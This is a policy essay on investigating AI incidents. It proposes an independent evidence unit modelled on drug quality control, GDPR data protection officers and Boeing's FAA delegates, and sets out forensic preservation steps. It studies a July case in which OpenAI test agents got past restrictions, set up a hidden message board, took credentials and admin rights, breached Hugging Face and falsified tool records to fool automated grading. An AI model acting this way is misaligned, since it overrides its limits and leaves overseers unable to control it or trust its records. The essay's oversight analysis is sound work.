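US drug regulation gives an internal unit the power to stop its own company's product. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires every drug manufacturer it covers to have such a unit. The unit can approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs, including drugs that another company makes under contract. It also approves or rejects any procedure that affects the drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A companion rule, the eCFR's *Production record review*, requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

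This makes the unit's approval a step in the production process. A manager who wants to ship a batch needs the unit's signature, and refusing to sign takes less courage than stopping a shipment already under way. The unit must also check that the company has fully investigated any errors in the production records. A similar rule for AI companies would require the unit to confirm that it had secured the evidence before responders rebuilt a compromised server or managers closed an incident. Responders could still disconnect the server immediately.

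The rule gives much less protection to the people who hold this power. The company must provide adequate laboratories, put the unit's responsibilities in writing and follow them. But the rule does not specify who appoints the unit's head, who sets the staff's pay or who may dismiss them. A plant manager could therefore control the career of the person whose signature the plant needs.

It is hard to judge how well the rule has worked in practice. *Tasks of Quality Control Unit during Validations*, an article for drug manufacturers, discusses a warning letter in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticised a quality control unit for failing to ensure that its company followed the drug manufacturing rules. The article explains that the FDA expects written procedures to show that the unit has the authority to review and approve work that affects quality. One letter is not enough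 to establish how often such units fail, and the criticism does not make clear whether managers had silenced this unit or it had done its job badly. The letter does show that the FDA checks whether a unit has used its authority as well as whether it exists, and an AI regulator would need to do the same.

### The data protection officer in EU law

EU law takes nearly the opposite approach. It protects the officeholder well but gives the office little power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law, monitors compliance and serves as the regulator's contact. Under Article 38, the organisation must involve the officer in data protection issues in good time and provide the necessary resources and access. It may not instruct the officer about the officer's tasks, or dismiss or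 penalise the officer for performing them. The officer may do other work as long as it creates no conflict of interests.

An AI statute should not copy the article as it stands, for two reasons. The officer can advise and monitor but cannot halt the processing of data. The officer also reports to the highest level of management, who should not be the ones receiving findings about themselves. An AI statute should require reporting to the non-executive directors instead.

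The leading case on how far the protection against dismissal goes is *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), decided by the CJEU, the EU's highest court. It concerned an employee of a German company who was both its data protection officer and the chair of its works council, the body that represents staff. X-FAB removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the state's data protection authority, and later argued that the two roles conflicted. The court read the GDPR as protecting an officer against any decision that ends the role, disadvantages the officer or amounts to a penalty, if the decision relates to the officer's performance of the job.

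Countries may go further, as Germany has. Its law allows an employer to remove an officer only for just cause, even when the reason has nothing to do with the officer's work. It also generally protects the person's employment for a year after the role ends. But the court ruled that such rules may not keep in office someone who lacks the necessary skills, fails to do the job or has a conflict of interests.

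That seems the right balance for an AI developer too, although strong protection can lead to long disputes. More than five years after X-FAB removed its officer, the courts had not finally decided whether he still held the post. An evidence unit could not function with two rival heads for that long, so the law should let a deputy run the unit while a dispute continues.

The GDPR also has the best evidence of how its protection works in practice. During 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated the position of these officers and analysed more than 17,000 replies from organisations and officers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's data protection regulators, published the results in *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). Most officers said that they had the means to do their work and received no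 instructions about how to do it, and that their organisations consulted them in most cases and followed their opinions fairly well. The EDPB called the results encouraging but found that too many officers lacked sufficient resources, independence or access to top management.

The full report, EDPB (2024), also found risks of conflicts of interest, even though official guidelines and the X-FAB judgment had already clarified the term. Some organisations gave officers additional tasks that caused these conflicts, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EDPB*. Several authorities also worried that some outside officers had too many clients to give each one enough time.

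These are self-reports, and an officer under pressure may not admit it to a regulator, so the mostly favourable answers probably make the protection look somewhat better than it is. Even so, most organisations appear able to work under a ban on instructing the officer. The more persistent problems concern resources and access to senior leadership, which a company can withhold without giving any instructions.

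### The Boeing staff who worked for the regulator

Boeing's certification staff are the closest comparison, because Boeing paid them but they were supposed to represent the interests of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA certifies aircraft in the United States and delegates part of this work to manufacturers, so some Boeing employees, known as authorised representatives, checked the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

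In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. During the investigation, a whistleblower gave the House Transportation Committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, at the height of the aircraft's certification. More than 520 members of the delegated unit had taken part. Of the representatives who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and about 31% had encountered it more than once. Staff blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as both the company's technical experts and the FAA's representatives.

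Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee in October 2019 that 97% of employees in the survey understood the process for reporting undue pressure. The company's chief engineer said that it trained managers in how to treat the representatives, and that the FAA had audited Boeing's follow-up and agreed with it. None of this contradicts the survey, because people can know how to report pressure and still be under it.

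The commercial stakes help explain why schedules mattered so much. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each aircraft delivered if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the 737 MAX and the older model. The committee estimated that requiring simulator training would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under that contract. An AI developer with a release date to meet may face similar pressure.

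The survey measured what people believed, so it does not prove that pressure on the representatives caused the faults behind the crashes. The committee's account also calls for some caution because its majority staff wrote the report, according to the House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). But the report also gives specific examples. Business Jet Traveler reports that in some of them, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and the design did not change enough as a result.

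The FAA, which oversaw the representatives, was also weak. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The agency sent Boeing two letters of investigation about possible undue pressure on members of the unit, but both came after the two crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020 (Claims Journal, 2020).

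Direct access to the board did not solve the problem either. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme, the company's top lawyer, the chief executive and the board that the pace of production endangered safety. The House Transportation Committee concluded that none of them responded sufficiently or quickly enough. After the second crash, he and his lawyers wrote three times to the head of the FAA, which took five months to arrange an interview and did so only under pressure from Congress. The committee found no evidence that the production problems he identified contributed to either crash, but his experience still shows that a right to send a warning does little good if the recipient has no duty to answer it.

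Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people an aircraft manufacturer selects for this work. Supervisors at makers of large aircraft face civil penalties if they interfere with it, and a manufacturer may not stop its representatives from talking to the FAA. The act also ordered an expert review of the companies that hold this delegated authority.

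The review panel published its report in February 2024, with 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Boeing had reorganised the management of its representatives, and the panel accepted that this had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that help decide who is laid off first.

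The most useful finding in the three precedents for designing an AI unit is that the company still controlled the representatives' pay and job security three years after Congress had outlawed interference. A ban on threats does little to stop a manager from retaliating with a smaller raise, because the manager can always give another reason for it. The committee that protects the head of an evidence unit should therefore also set the staff's pay and layoff rankings.

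### Objections to a separate unit

A separate unit may soon know less than the people it investigates. AI methods change quickly, and Schuett already finds few candidates who understand both AI and auditing. Boeing's representatives, by contrast, kept their engineering jobs and so kept their knowledge, but some blamed that dual role for the pressure they felt.

Fixed-term secondments are a compromise between the two. An engineer could spend two years in the unit, stay away from cases involving their former team, and return to research at a grade and salary the committee had guaranteed in advance. The unit would still know less than the research teams about some technical questions, but most of its work depends on knowing which records should exist and recognising an incomplete answer. Outside specialists can help with the rest.

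Keeping the unit involved in informal decisions is harder. On-call staff gave the June 27 advice to let OpenAI's hacking evaluation continue, and a seat on a safety committee would not have brought the unit into that conversation. Schuett suggests that auditors sit in on discussions of test results and challenge biased readings. *Position of the Data Protection Officer*, a legal commentary on the GDPR, recommends a binding process that lets a new use of personal data start only after the officer has had time to review it. The commentary adds that failing to involve the officer properly can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover.

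Neither measure covers unrecorded conversations. The law can still require a written record of a few important decisions, such as continuing a run after a security alert or releasing a model despite a safety objection. If staff had to enter these decisions in a log open to the unit, a missing entry would itself be a breach, and the unit would not have to prove what anyone said. The list of decisions would have to stay short, or engineers would fill in the log without thinking.

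The unit may also become a formality. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident policies but failed to fix known weaknesses before attackers exploited them in 2017. Schuett raises a related worry that a company's reputation may depend more on having an audit than on what the audit contains. A powerless unit could do harm by reassuring directors and regulators who would otherwise ask more questions.

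A regulator can check whether the unit is working by looking, for example, at how many holds it has imposed, how quickly managers answer its questions, and whether its objections have ever changed a decision. If a developer has regular incidents and its unit has never imposed a hold or recorded a dissent, an inspector should find out why. The unit could inflate these numbers with trivial cases, so inspectors would also need to read a sample of its files. These checks reduce the risk that the unit is only a formality, but they don't remove it. As Schuett says of internal audit, the benefits depend on the people who do the work. A statute can't guarantee that the unit's head will be willing to be unpopular.

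Executives will add that all this slows them down. Schuett agrees that it could, and suggests that internal audit might have delayed the release of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are expensive too, and cites the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after Google's chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak because those mistakes were factual errors, not a safety failure. The better answer is that most of the unit's powers delay nothing. A hold, for example, preserves files while work continues. A stop does delay work, but it expires within days unless the directors extend it.

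### Model clauses

In the clauses below, the power to halt work comes from drug manufacturing, and the ban on instructions comes from the GDPR. The rules on staff pay and on answering warnings address what went wrong at Boeing. The time limits are judgements, as no study supports one exact figure over another. A legislature would have to add definitions and penalties. Until one acts, a large developer could put the same text into its published SB 53 framework.

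1. Appointment and removal. The non-executive members of the board safety committee shall appoint the head of the unit for a single term of five years. Only they may remove the head, and only for incapacity, serious misconduct, an unresolved conflict of interests or persistent failure to perform the role. They shall send the regulator written reasons at least 30 days before a removal takes effect. They may suspend the head on full pay during that time, and the deputy shall act as head until any dispute ends.

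2. Pay and careers. The same members shall set the pay, promotion and layoff ranking of the head and staff of the unit. No part of that pay may depend on the developer's share price, revenue or release dates. When a person joins the unit from elsewhere in the company, the developer shall replace any unvested shares with a fixed cash sum, payable on the original dates. For one year after a person leaves the unit for another post at the company, the developer may dismiss that person only for just cause.

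3. Budget. The committee shall approve a budget for the unit every two years, including computing power and a reserve for major incidents. The developer may not reduce it during that period without giving the regulator written reasons.

4. Access. The unit shall have standing access to transcripts, system logs, training records, incident communications and the developer's log of safety decisions. It may obtain other records and interview any member of staff when it opens a case. The developer may apply reasonable security controls, but only the committee or internal audit may review the records of what the unit has examined.

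5. Holds and stops. The unit may order any person in the company to preserve material relevant to an actual or suspected incident, and the order takes effect immediately. It may stop a training or testing run for up to 72 hours if it reasonably believes that the run is continuing an incident or destroying evidence. The committee may lift or extend the stop, and shall record its reasons in writing.

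6. Direct communication. No person may instruct the unit on the content of its findings. The head shall meet the committee at least four times a year without executives present, and may communicate with the regulator at any time without permission. The committee and the regulator shall each answer a written safety warning from the head within 14 days and state what action they will take.

7. Dissent. The unit may attach a dissent to any incident report that the developer files, and may report an event that the developer has decided not to report. The developer shall forward any dissent to the regulator unaltered. Once a year the unit shall publish a summary of its work and its dissents, and only the regulator may approve redactions.

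## Securing the evidence after an incident

The power to order a hold is of little use unless the unit's on-call staff know what to do in the first few hours. The sequence of their work matters because some mistakes can't be undone, such as letting an engineer wipe a disk before anyone has copied it.

In a hypothetical case, an AI customer service agent running on a company's server emails a file of customer records to a stranger at 2:00 p.m. At 2:20 the on-call engineer finds out and wants to wipe the server and reinstall its software.

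### The steps in order

As soon as staff suspect an incident, the unit declares a hold that names the systems, dates and people it covers. The hold has to apply to automated systems too. Many companies delete old logs and chat messages automatically, so evidence can be lost even when staff follow the hold, unless someone switches off the deletion job. AI agents with permission to clean up storage pose the same problem. The hold lasts until the unit lifts it in writing.

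Next, the unit collects the remaining evidence in the order it will disappear, which investigators call the order of volatility. In the invented case, the chip that ran the model lost the contents of its memory within seconds. The full text that the agent read before it sent the email survives only if the server logged it. The server's memory lasts until someone restarts the machine, its log lasts a week, and the model's weights will last for years. The unit should therefore copy the server's memory first, then the log, and leave the weights until the next day, even if it expects the weights to explain the most.

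Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for collecting evidence from AI systems, adapted from a shorter, older guideline for ordinary computers. It starts with chip memory, followed by the text assembled for the model, network traffic, the host computer's memory, logs, the documents the model can search, the agent's saved notes and action records, the weights, and finally the training data. They admit that recovering chip memory is mostly not yet practical unless the company set up recording beforehand. A responder should not spend an hour trying to recover it while logs are being overwritten.

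The engineer should copy the server before repairing it. They can cut its network connection at once, which stops further emails and leaves the contents in place, but switching the server off would erase its memory. If the server is a virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a larger one), the engineer can usually freeze it and save memory and disk together. The copy should cover the whole disk, including space that the system marks as empty, because deleted files often remain there.

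The unit then computes a cryptographic hash of each copy. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file of any size, and it works like a fingerprint because even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. If the unit hashes the server's log at 2:40 p.m. and an investigator gets the same string from the file a year later, nobody has changed the log in between.

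A matching hash does not show whether the log was changed in the 40 minutes before the unit recorded the hash, or whether the log was accurate to begin with. Anyone who can alter both the file and the recorded hash can make them match again. The unit should therefore send its list of hashes to someone outside the company, such as the regulator, on the same day. The list reveals almost nothing about a long file, although an outsider could guess the contents of a very short one and check the guess against the hash.

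The unit keeps a chain of custody from the first copy onwards. This record shows who took each copy, from which machine, when and how, and who has opened or moved it since. Every entry should name a person, because an entry such as "Files removed, 17:10" is nearly useless to an investigator who suspects that the wrong person removed them.

The copies must go where neither the staff involved nor the models can change them. Write-once storage works because it accepts new files but blocks changes and deletions for a set period, even by administrators. It should have its own accounts and passwords, which the unit keeps outside the company's ordinary systems. The agents in July read OpenAI's stored secrets, so they could have accessed an archive whose key was among them.

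Finally, the unit lists what evidence is missing and why. In the invented case, it might record that chip memory could not be recovered and that the server logged no prompts before 1:55 p.m. Without this list, a later reader may take a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

### What each party can collect

These steps assume that the unit has access to the evidence, which few people outside the developer have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigators by their level of access. Their hypothetical case, in which a financial assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, has one investigator at each level.

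| | Developer | Business customer | Regulator or outside response team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can collect | Weights and saved versions, training data and settings, all logs | Logs, prompts, searchable documents, records of tool use, configuration | Inputs, outputs and timing, plus whatever the others hand over |
| Can preserve | Hashed and signed copies of weights and data | Dated snapshots of material that keeps changing | Transcripts with times, and the version name the developer reported |
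| Finding in the hypothetical case | Corrupted training examples led to the behaviour | The documents alone did not reproduce it, and the policy checks ran as configured | The behaviour was systematic, but its cause stayed unclear |
| Confidence | High | Medium | Low |

The confidence levels are part of the story and were not measured. The paper describes its workflow as "a first scaffold, not a validated standard" and does not test it on a set of real investigations. "High" refers only to technical access, and a developer with complete access may still have reasons to interpret the evidence favorably.

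The evidence most likely to explain an incident is often the hardest for the injured party to get. Prompts and tool traffic disappear quickly, and the customer has them only if it was already recording. Weights and training data last for years, but the developer holds them. A business customer should therefore preserve its own logs, prompts and documents on the first day, and ask the developer in writing to keep the exact model version that was running.

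That request is urgent. In the hypothetical case, the regulator learns too late that the developer has updated the model, so nobody outside the company can test the version that did the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped link between a model's behaviour and the version, settings and documents that produced it. No standard tool does this yet. A developer could partly achieve this by hashing every model version before using it and recording that hash in each log entry. Outsiders would still have to trust the logging system, but the developer could no longer swap one version for another without creating a mismatch with the logged hash.

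The EU AI Act, which takes effect in stages, will help a little by requiring high-risk AI systems to log events automatically so that investigators can reconstruct how the systems functioned. These logs should help a customer's investigator more than someone looking into a developer's internal tests.

### What to keep before anything goes wrong

An investigator can copy only what the company recorded. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers, by default, keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it. Each record should include the time, the model version, and user and session identifiers that do not reveal anyone's name. When an agent uses a tool, the developer should record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and any errors. The developer should also keep a change log for every new version, covering training data,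 feedback and training methods, so that investigators can see whether a recent change introduced the fault. Settings such as random seeds should be kept too, because a rerun without them may behave differently.

The July investigation shows how missing even one of these items can hamper investigators. The transcripts that METR received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said that it could not feasibly reconstruct them within its limits of time and computing power. METR had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the real time. When it tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough for most purposes, but an error could still make a crucial action appear to come before a security alert when it came after, or vice versa.

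Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep records for a default period and extend it when an investigation requires it, with longer periods for riskier uses such as agents that handle people's money. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies.

A 30-day limit on keeping records would have been too short in July. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents wrote their first file to the internal software server on April 20, 91 days before the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. A 30-day limit would have erased everything from before June 20, including the first post on the agents' message board and their first unauthorised access to the internet. The comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, whose limit applies to customers' data, but it suggests that developers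 should treat customer data and internal test records differently. Internal tests usually involve no customers, so a developer could keep the transcripts for a year or more with little effect on anyone's privacy.

Customers' records are another matter. People tell AI systems about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and a complete archive of those conversations can harm them even if no incident ever occurs. Thieves may steal it, staff may browse it, and a court may order the company to hand it over. Several measures reduce the danger:

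- The developer can replace names with random identifiers and keep the key to them in a separate system, which staff may open only for a named case.
- A hold can cover particular systems, dates and accounts, so that ordinary deletion continues everywhere else.
- The unit can seal the original and give most investigators a redacted copy. Redaction changes the file and therefore its hash, so the custody record needs both hashes and the name of whoever made the redactions.
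- When the hold ends, the unit can delete the material and record that it did so.

Redaction may remove the sentence that triggered the agent's behavior, and a narrow hold may miss an account that nobody yet suspects. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer stores no data, so a hold would have nothing to preserve. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible and suggest strict limits on who qualifies for such agreements.

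Even an internal test can leave other people's data in the evidence. In July the agents copied rows from private Hugging Face datasets and posted working credentials to their message board. A unit that preserves such a board is storing stolen credentials, so it should warn the owners immediately and give them time to replace the credentials before more investigators read the files.

### OpenAI's handling of the July evidence

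OpenAI had to do most of this under pressure, and its technical report is the fullest public account of how a developer did it. The table groups the measures by purpose, and its last column lists questions that OpenAI does not answer.

| Date | Containment | Preservation | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 5–6 | Took the compromised software server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, put a rebuilt server into service | Preserved the old server's storage | Whether anyone captured its memory or hashed the copy, and who held it |
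| July 19 | Began stopping the hacking tests | No specific measure reported | Whether anyone froze the affected machines first |
| July 20 and after | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages, wiped and reinstalled compromised machines, started rebuilding the wider system | Collected the message board; saved agents' files from an account at an outside storage service | Whether staff copied the machines before wiping them |
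| By July 23 | Reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family | Locked down the weights | Whether anyone hashed the weights |
| July 25–29 | Stopped training and use of the research model and its derivatives; found and shut down one more saved version | Later moved saved versions to restricted storage | When the move took place |

OpenAI does not mention a legal hold, hashes or a chain of custody in the report. This is only weak evidence that they were absent, because a public technical report may leave them out, and the outside lawyers and security company CrowdStrike, who took part in the response, would normally insist on them. But an outsider cannot confirm that the files METR later studied were the ones OpenAI's staff first copied. A page of hashes and custody entries would have settled this with little effort.

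The July 5 response shows why repairing a system can compete with preserving evidence. The server supplied software to OpenAI's research systems and had been down since late the previous day. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, and the rebuilt server was running at 01:16, less than five and a half hours later. They still saved a copy of the old server's storage. OpenAI can date agents' files on that server back to April, probably largely because of this copy. Anything in the server's memory may already have been lost when it failed.

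Two weeks later, on July 19, an alert went off at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read the stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine, and created an administrator account on the software server that held their message board. Faster containment would have protected both the evidence and the company.

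The chronology for that afternoon also shows why custody entries need names. At 17:11, 26 minutes before responders began stopping the tests, someone deleted workloads and storage volumes that agents had created. OpenAI does not say who. The deletion was containment if staff did it but destruction of evidence if the agents did, and an investigator would want to know which before relying on anything else from that system.

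OpenAI handled the agents' stored files particularly well. The agents had been keeping them in a user's account at an outside storage service, where anyone could see some of them. OpenAI set up a process to preserve the files as well as remove them, and responders found among them the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations. Deleting everything at once would have ended the exposure sooner but might have destroyed that evidence.

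The wiped machines are more troubling. The agents controlled some of them on July 19, so their disks could have held traces of what the agents did there. That evidence is gone unless somebody copied the disks before they were wiped, and OpenAI could easily say so if somebody did.

Locking away the weights improved security but made the investigation harder. METR could not query the research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Investigators can still run controlled tests on a sealed model later if someone can show that it is the same model. OpenAI moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. Encrypting a file under a new key changes its contents on disk, so a hash of the old encrypted file would no longer match. The unit should therefore hash the unencrypted weights before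 anyone changes the keys. OpenAI found an extra saved version on July 29, six days after it had reported the model family shut down, so the unit should also list every saved version when it declares the hold.

A sign-off rule like the one in drug manufacturing would settle most of these conflicts, because nobody could wipe a system until the unit confirmed that it had a copy. The rule would need an exception for a system that is still attacking others and cannot be isolated. In that case, responders should do whatever stops the attack and record what they destroyed and who decided to destroy it.

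Future tools will make this rule more important. OpenAI is building a way to halt tests across the whole company, and another that would end a test automatically if the staff it pages do not respond. It also plans to decide who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, but the examples it gives do not include preserving evidence. An automatic stop should freeze and copy a test before ending it, because otherwise faster containment will leave investigators with less evidence.

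### Testing whether the records are complete

A perfectly preserved file can still record only a small part of what happened. METR's work at OpenAI is a good public example of how outsiders can check whether the preserved evidence is missing much of the incident.

The message board came from files that OpenAI says it collected on July 20. The relevant storage area held about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million began with a prefix that the agents used for messages. Most of these were fragments, because agents had cut files into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling what it could, METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. All three totals are accurate, but the largest is nearly 300 times the smallest, so anyone publishing a figure needs to explain how the files were filtered.

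METR received only the 1.2 million entries. It examined the other 18.8 million with the help of an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication. This check was sensible, but METR did not work with that data directly. Agents had also communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. OpenAI estimated that this one storage area held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the software server. METR found the estimate plausible but did not investigate it carefully.

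The transcripts were a bigger problem. METR first worked with about 285 of them, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for terms connected with known steps of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find the agents whose actions investigators already understand. To see what was missing, METR took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR could trace only three of those. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and traced six.

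Fifteen messages are too few to give a reliable percentage. With six successes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 68% (a 95% confidence interval, the range that would contain the true value in 95 of 100 such exercises). OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 messages, about 300 of which clearly concerned the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated the true share at roughly 30%, which means the keyword search had left out about 70% of the relevant activity.

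OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some that METR already had. They came from a simpler search for every test transcript from July 7 to July 13 that mentioned the message board. The combined set came to about 1,300, and METR learned only from this larger set that agents had successfully falsified some of their own records.

METR repeated its test on the larger set with a new random sample of 100 messages, excluding files. An AI agent searched the transcripts and, for 93 messages, found the exact action that had produced each one. For six more, it found the likely author but not the action, often because the transcript ended early or was missing a section. It could not identify an author for the remaining message.

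METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 supports these claims less firmly than the wording suggests:

- With 99 authors found out of 100, the best estimate is 99%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 94.6% to almost 100%. At the low end, about 3,400 of the roughly 63,000 non-file messages would have no author in the set.
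- With 93 actions found, the interval runs from 86% to 97%. METR's "a bit over 90%" is a fair description, but the true figure could be lower.
- If a share *q* of the messages belongs to some hidden group, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. For a group of 630 messages, or 1% of the total, that chance is 37%. For a group of 63 it is 90%.
- A single decisive message had only about a one in 630 chance of being in the sample.

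The sample is therefore good evidence that METR had most of the activity, but it cannot rule out a small group of agents doing something unusual, which may matter most in an investigation. A larger sample would have lowered the upper limit on the missing share. If METR had tried to trace 1,000 messages and failed on ten, the limit would have fallen from 5.4% to below 2%. To find something rare, though, investigators have to search for it directly. METR also did this, with a dozen automated searches for particular kinds of behaviour.

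Investigators cannot find messages deleted before July 20, or agents that never posted, by sampling the board, however large the sample. They would need another source, such as a list of every test run that OpenAI started, which they could compare with the transcripts they received.

### Records that the agents could alter

Evidence must be accurate as well as complete. METR found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, in which agents had falsified entries showing what their tools had done. The agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scoring of their test, but the transcripts later became evidence, and a reader who trusted every line would have been misled about what happened.

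All the falsified entries that METR found were small, obvious experiments. It saw no sign of an agent rewriting a long stretch of its history. The true number of falsified entries is probably higher than 96, since the AI system that searched for them missed some known cases, and a skilful forgery would be harder to spot than a crude one. METR considered extensive hidden tampering unlikely because it would have expected to see some attempts between the simple experiments and a perfect forgery. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the agents having progressed gradually and left traces.

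OpenAI, by contrast, reports that it observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both accounts could be correct if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received, or if OpenAI was describing other test runs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and neither report resolves the difference. A developer that gives transcripts to outsiders should say whether they are the same records its own monitors use.

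The message board has a similar weakness, because agents could edit or delete messages for part of the week before OpenAI collected it on July 20. According to OpenAI's chronology, agents obtained administrator rights on the rebuilt server on July 13 and regained them on July 19. METR saw some agents try to delete or change messages but saw none succeed. It thought a significant alteration unlikely but could not rule one out, partly because it had no transcripts from July 19.

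Hashing the collection on July 20 would have revealed only later changes. If OpenAI had automatically copied the server's contents to write-once storage every night, investigators could have compared the July 12 and July 20 copies to see which old messages had changed. Without such copies, the best check is a record from a machine that the agents never controlled, such as a separate network log. Investigators should look for such a record of any event on which a major conclusion depends, and say so when they cannot find one.

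### A timetable for the first 72 hours

Deadlines could help a unit secure the evidence while the company hurries to recover. One proposed timetable, posted on an online forum, reserves the first six hours for preserving evidence. Staff secure the logs, record the versions of the model and the test, restrict access, and write down their observations separately from their interpretations. By the end of the first day, the company produces a preliminary report and an outside evaluator gets secure access to the evidence. On the second day, experts assess the incident while public officials decide how to respond, and the public is told on the third day.

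The author presents this as an early-stage idea meant to attract criticism, and nobody has tested it. It also leaves out hashes and the order of volatility. Still, preserving evidence before explaining the incident is sound, and OpenAI's response gives a rough idea of how realistic the proposed deadlines are. If the clock started with the alert on July 19, OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours and informed the public within 72. METR's team arrived on July 29, long after the deadline for bringing in outside evaluators.

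If the timetable's six hours for preservation are counted from July 5, OpenAI had the rebuilt server running before they ended. A deadline would not have prevented this, because the staff were already moving fast. They needed a rule about whether to preserve the evidence or rebuild the server first.

The timetable also has no defined starting event, and in July that mattered more than the length of any stage. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings for weeks before anyone treated them as parts of one incident. A developer could start the timetable whenever someone logs unexplained agent activity outside a test's limits, even if the cause looks harmless. Most of these alarms would not turn out to be incidents, so the automatic response should take little effort: a hold on the relevant systems, a copy of whatever will be lost first, and a list of hashes. After six hours, the unit could either release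 the hold, with a written reason, or open a case.

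## Interpreting evidence when the developer has an interest in the answer

Once the unit has secured the files, someone has to interpret them. The people best able to do that usually work for the developer, which stands to gain or lose from their conclusions.

A company may lose revenue if customers stop trusting its models and leave. Staff who hold shares lose money when the company's value falls. A written admission of fault creates liability because it may be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A finding that a model is unsafe can delay the next release. A reputation for carelessness makes it harder to hire researchers or persuade legislators.

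A company that sells AI may have an interest in playing an incident down, but it can also gain from a frightening account of what AI attackers can do. OpenAI ends one of its lessons from the July incident by urging "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". The advice may well be right, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in giving it.

A developer's interest in the answer can bias an investigation without anyone lying. An analyst who finds a reassuring explanation tends to stop there, while one who finds an alarming explanation checks it again, asks a colleague and looks for an innocent alternative. Over a long investigation, more of the alarming findings are discarded. METR acknowledges that similar pressure affected its judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction in its work at OpenAI, because it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them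 from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions. An employee with a salary and shares at stake is under more pressure than METR, which took no fee from OpenAI.

### Six points where interest enters

Small biases compound because an investigation is a series of judgements. Suppose an unwelcome fact has an 80% chance of being kept at each of six decisions. Its chance of reaching the final report is then 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reviewer who checks only the last decision may find little wrong, because most of the loss would have happened earlier.

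The company is the first to decide whether an event counts as an incident. In May, OpenAI agents turned a dormant German wiki into a message board for getting round their restrictions. Two outside researchers found 15,000 edits there by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. Satter reported for Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI then acknowledged the "wiki incident" and argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that nobody intended (Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

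That defence is partly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that OpenAI had already agreed to the reporting deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, but acknowledges that a wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the Code's categories cleanly. When no category fits, a company can stay silent without breaking a clear rule. According to Fortune (2026), the European Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report on the wiki, but not when. Two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said that the company refused to answer.

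The developer must next decide how severe the incident was, and the rating depends heavily on the scale. If the scale measures only harm, an agent that escapes its test environment and then does nothing will rate near zero. METR's public catalogue grades incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, and the same escape could rate high on that scale. A developer that chooses its scale after the incident can therefore pick one that gives the rating it wants.

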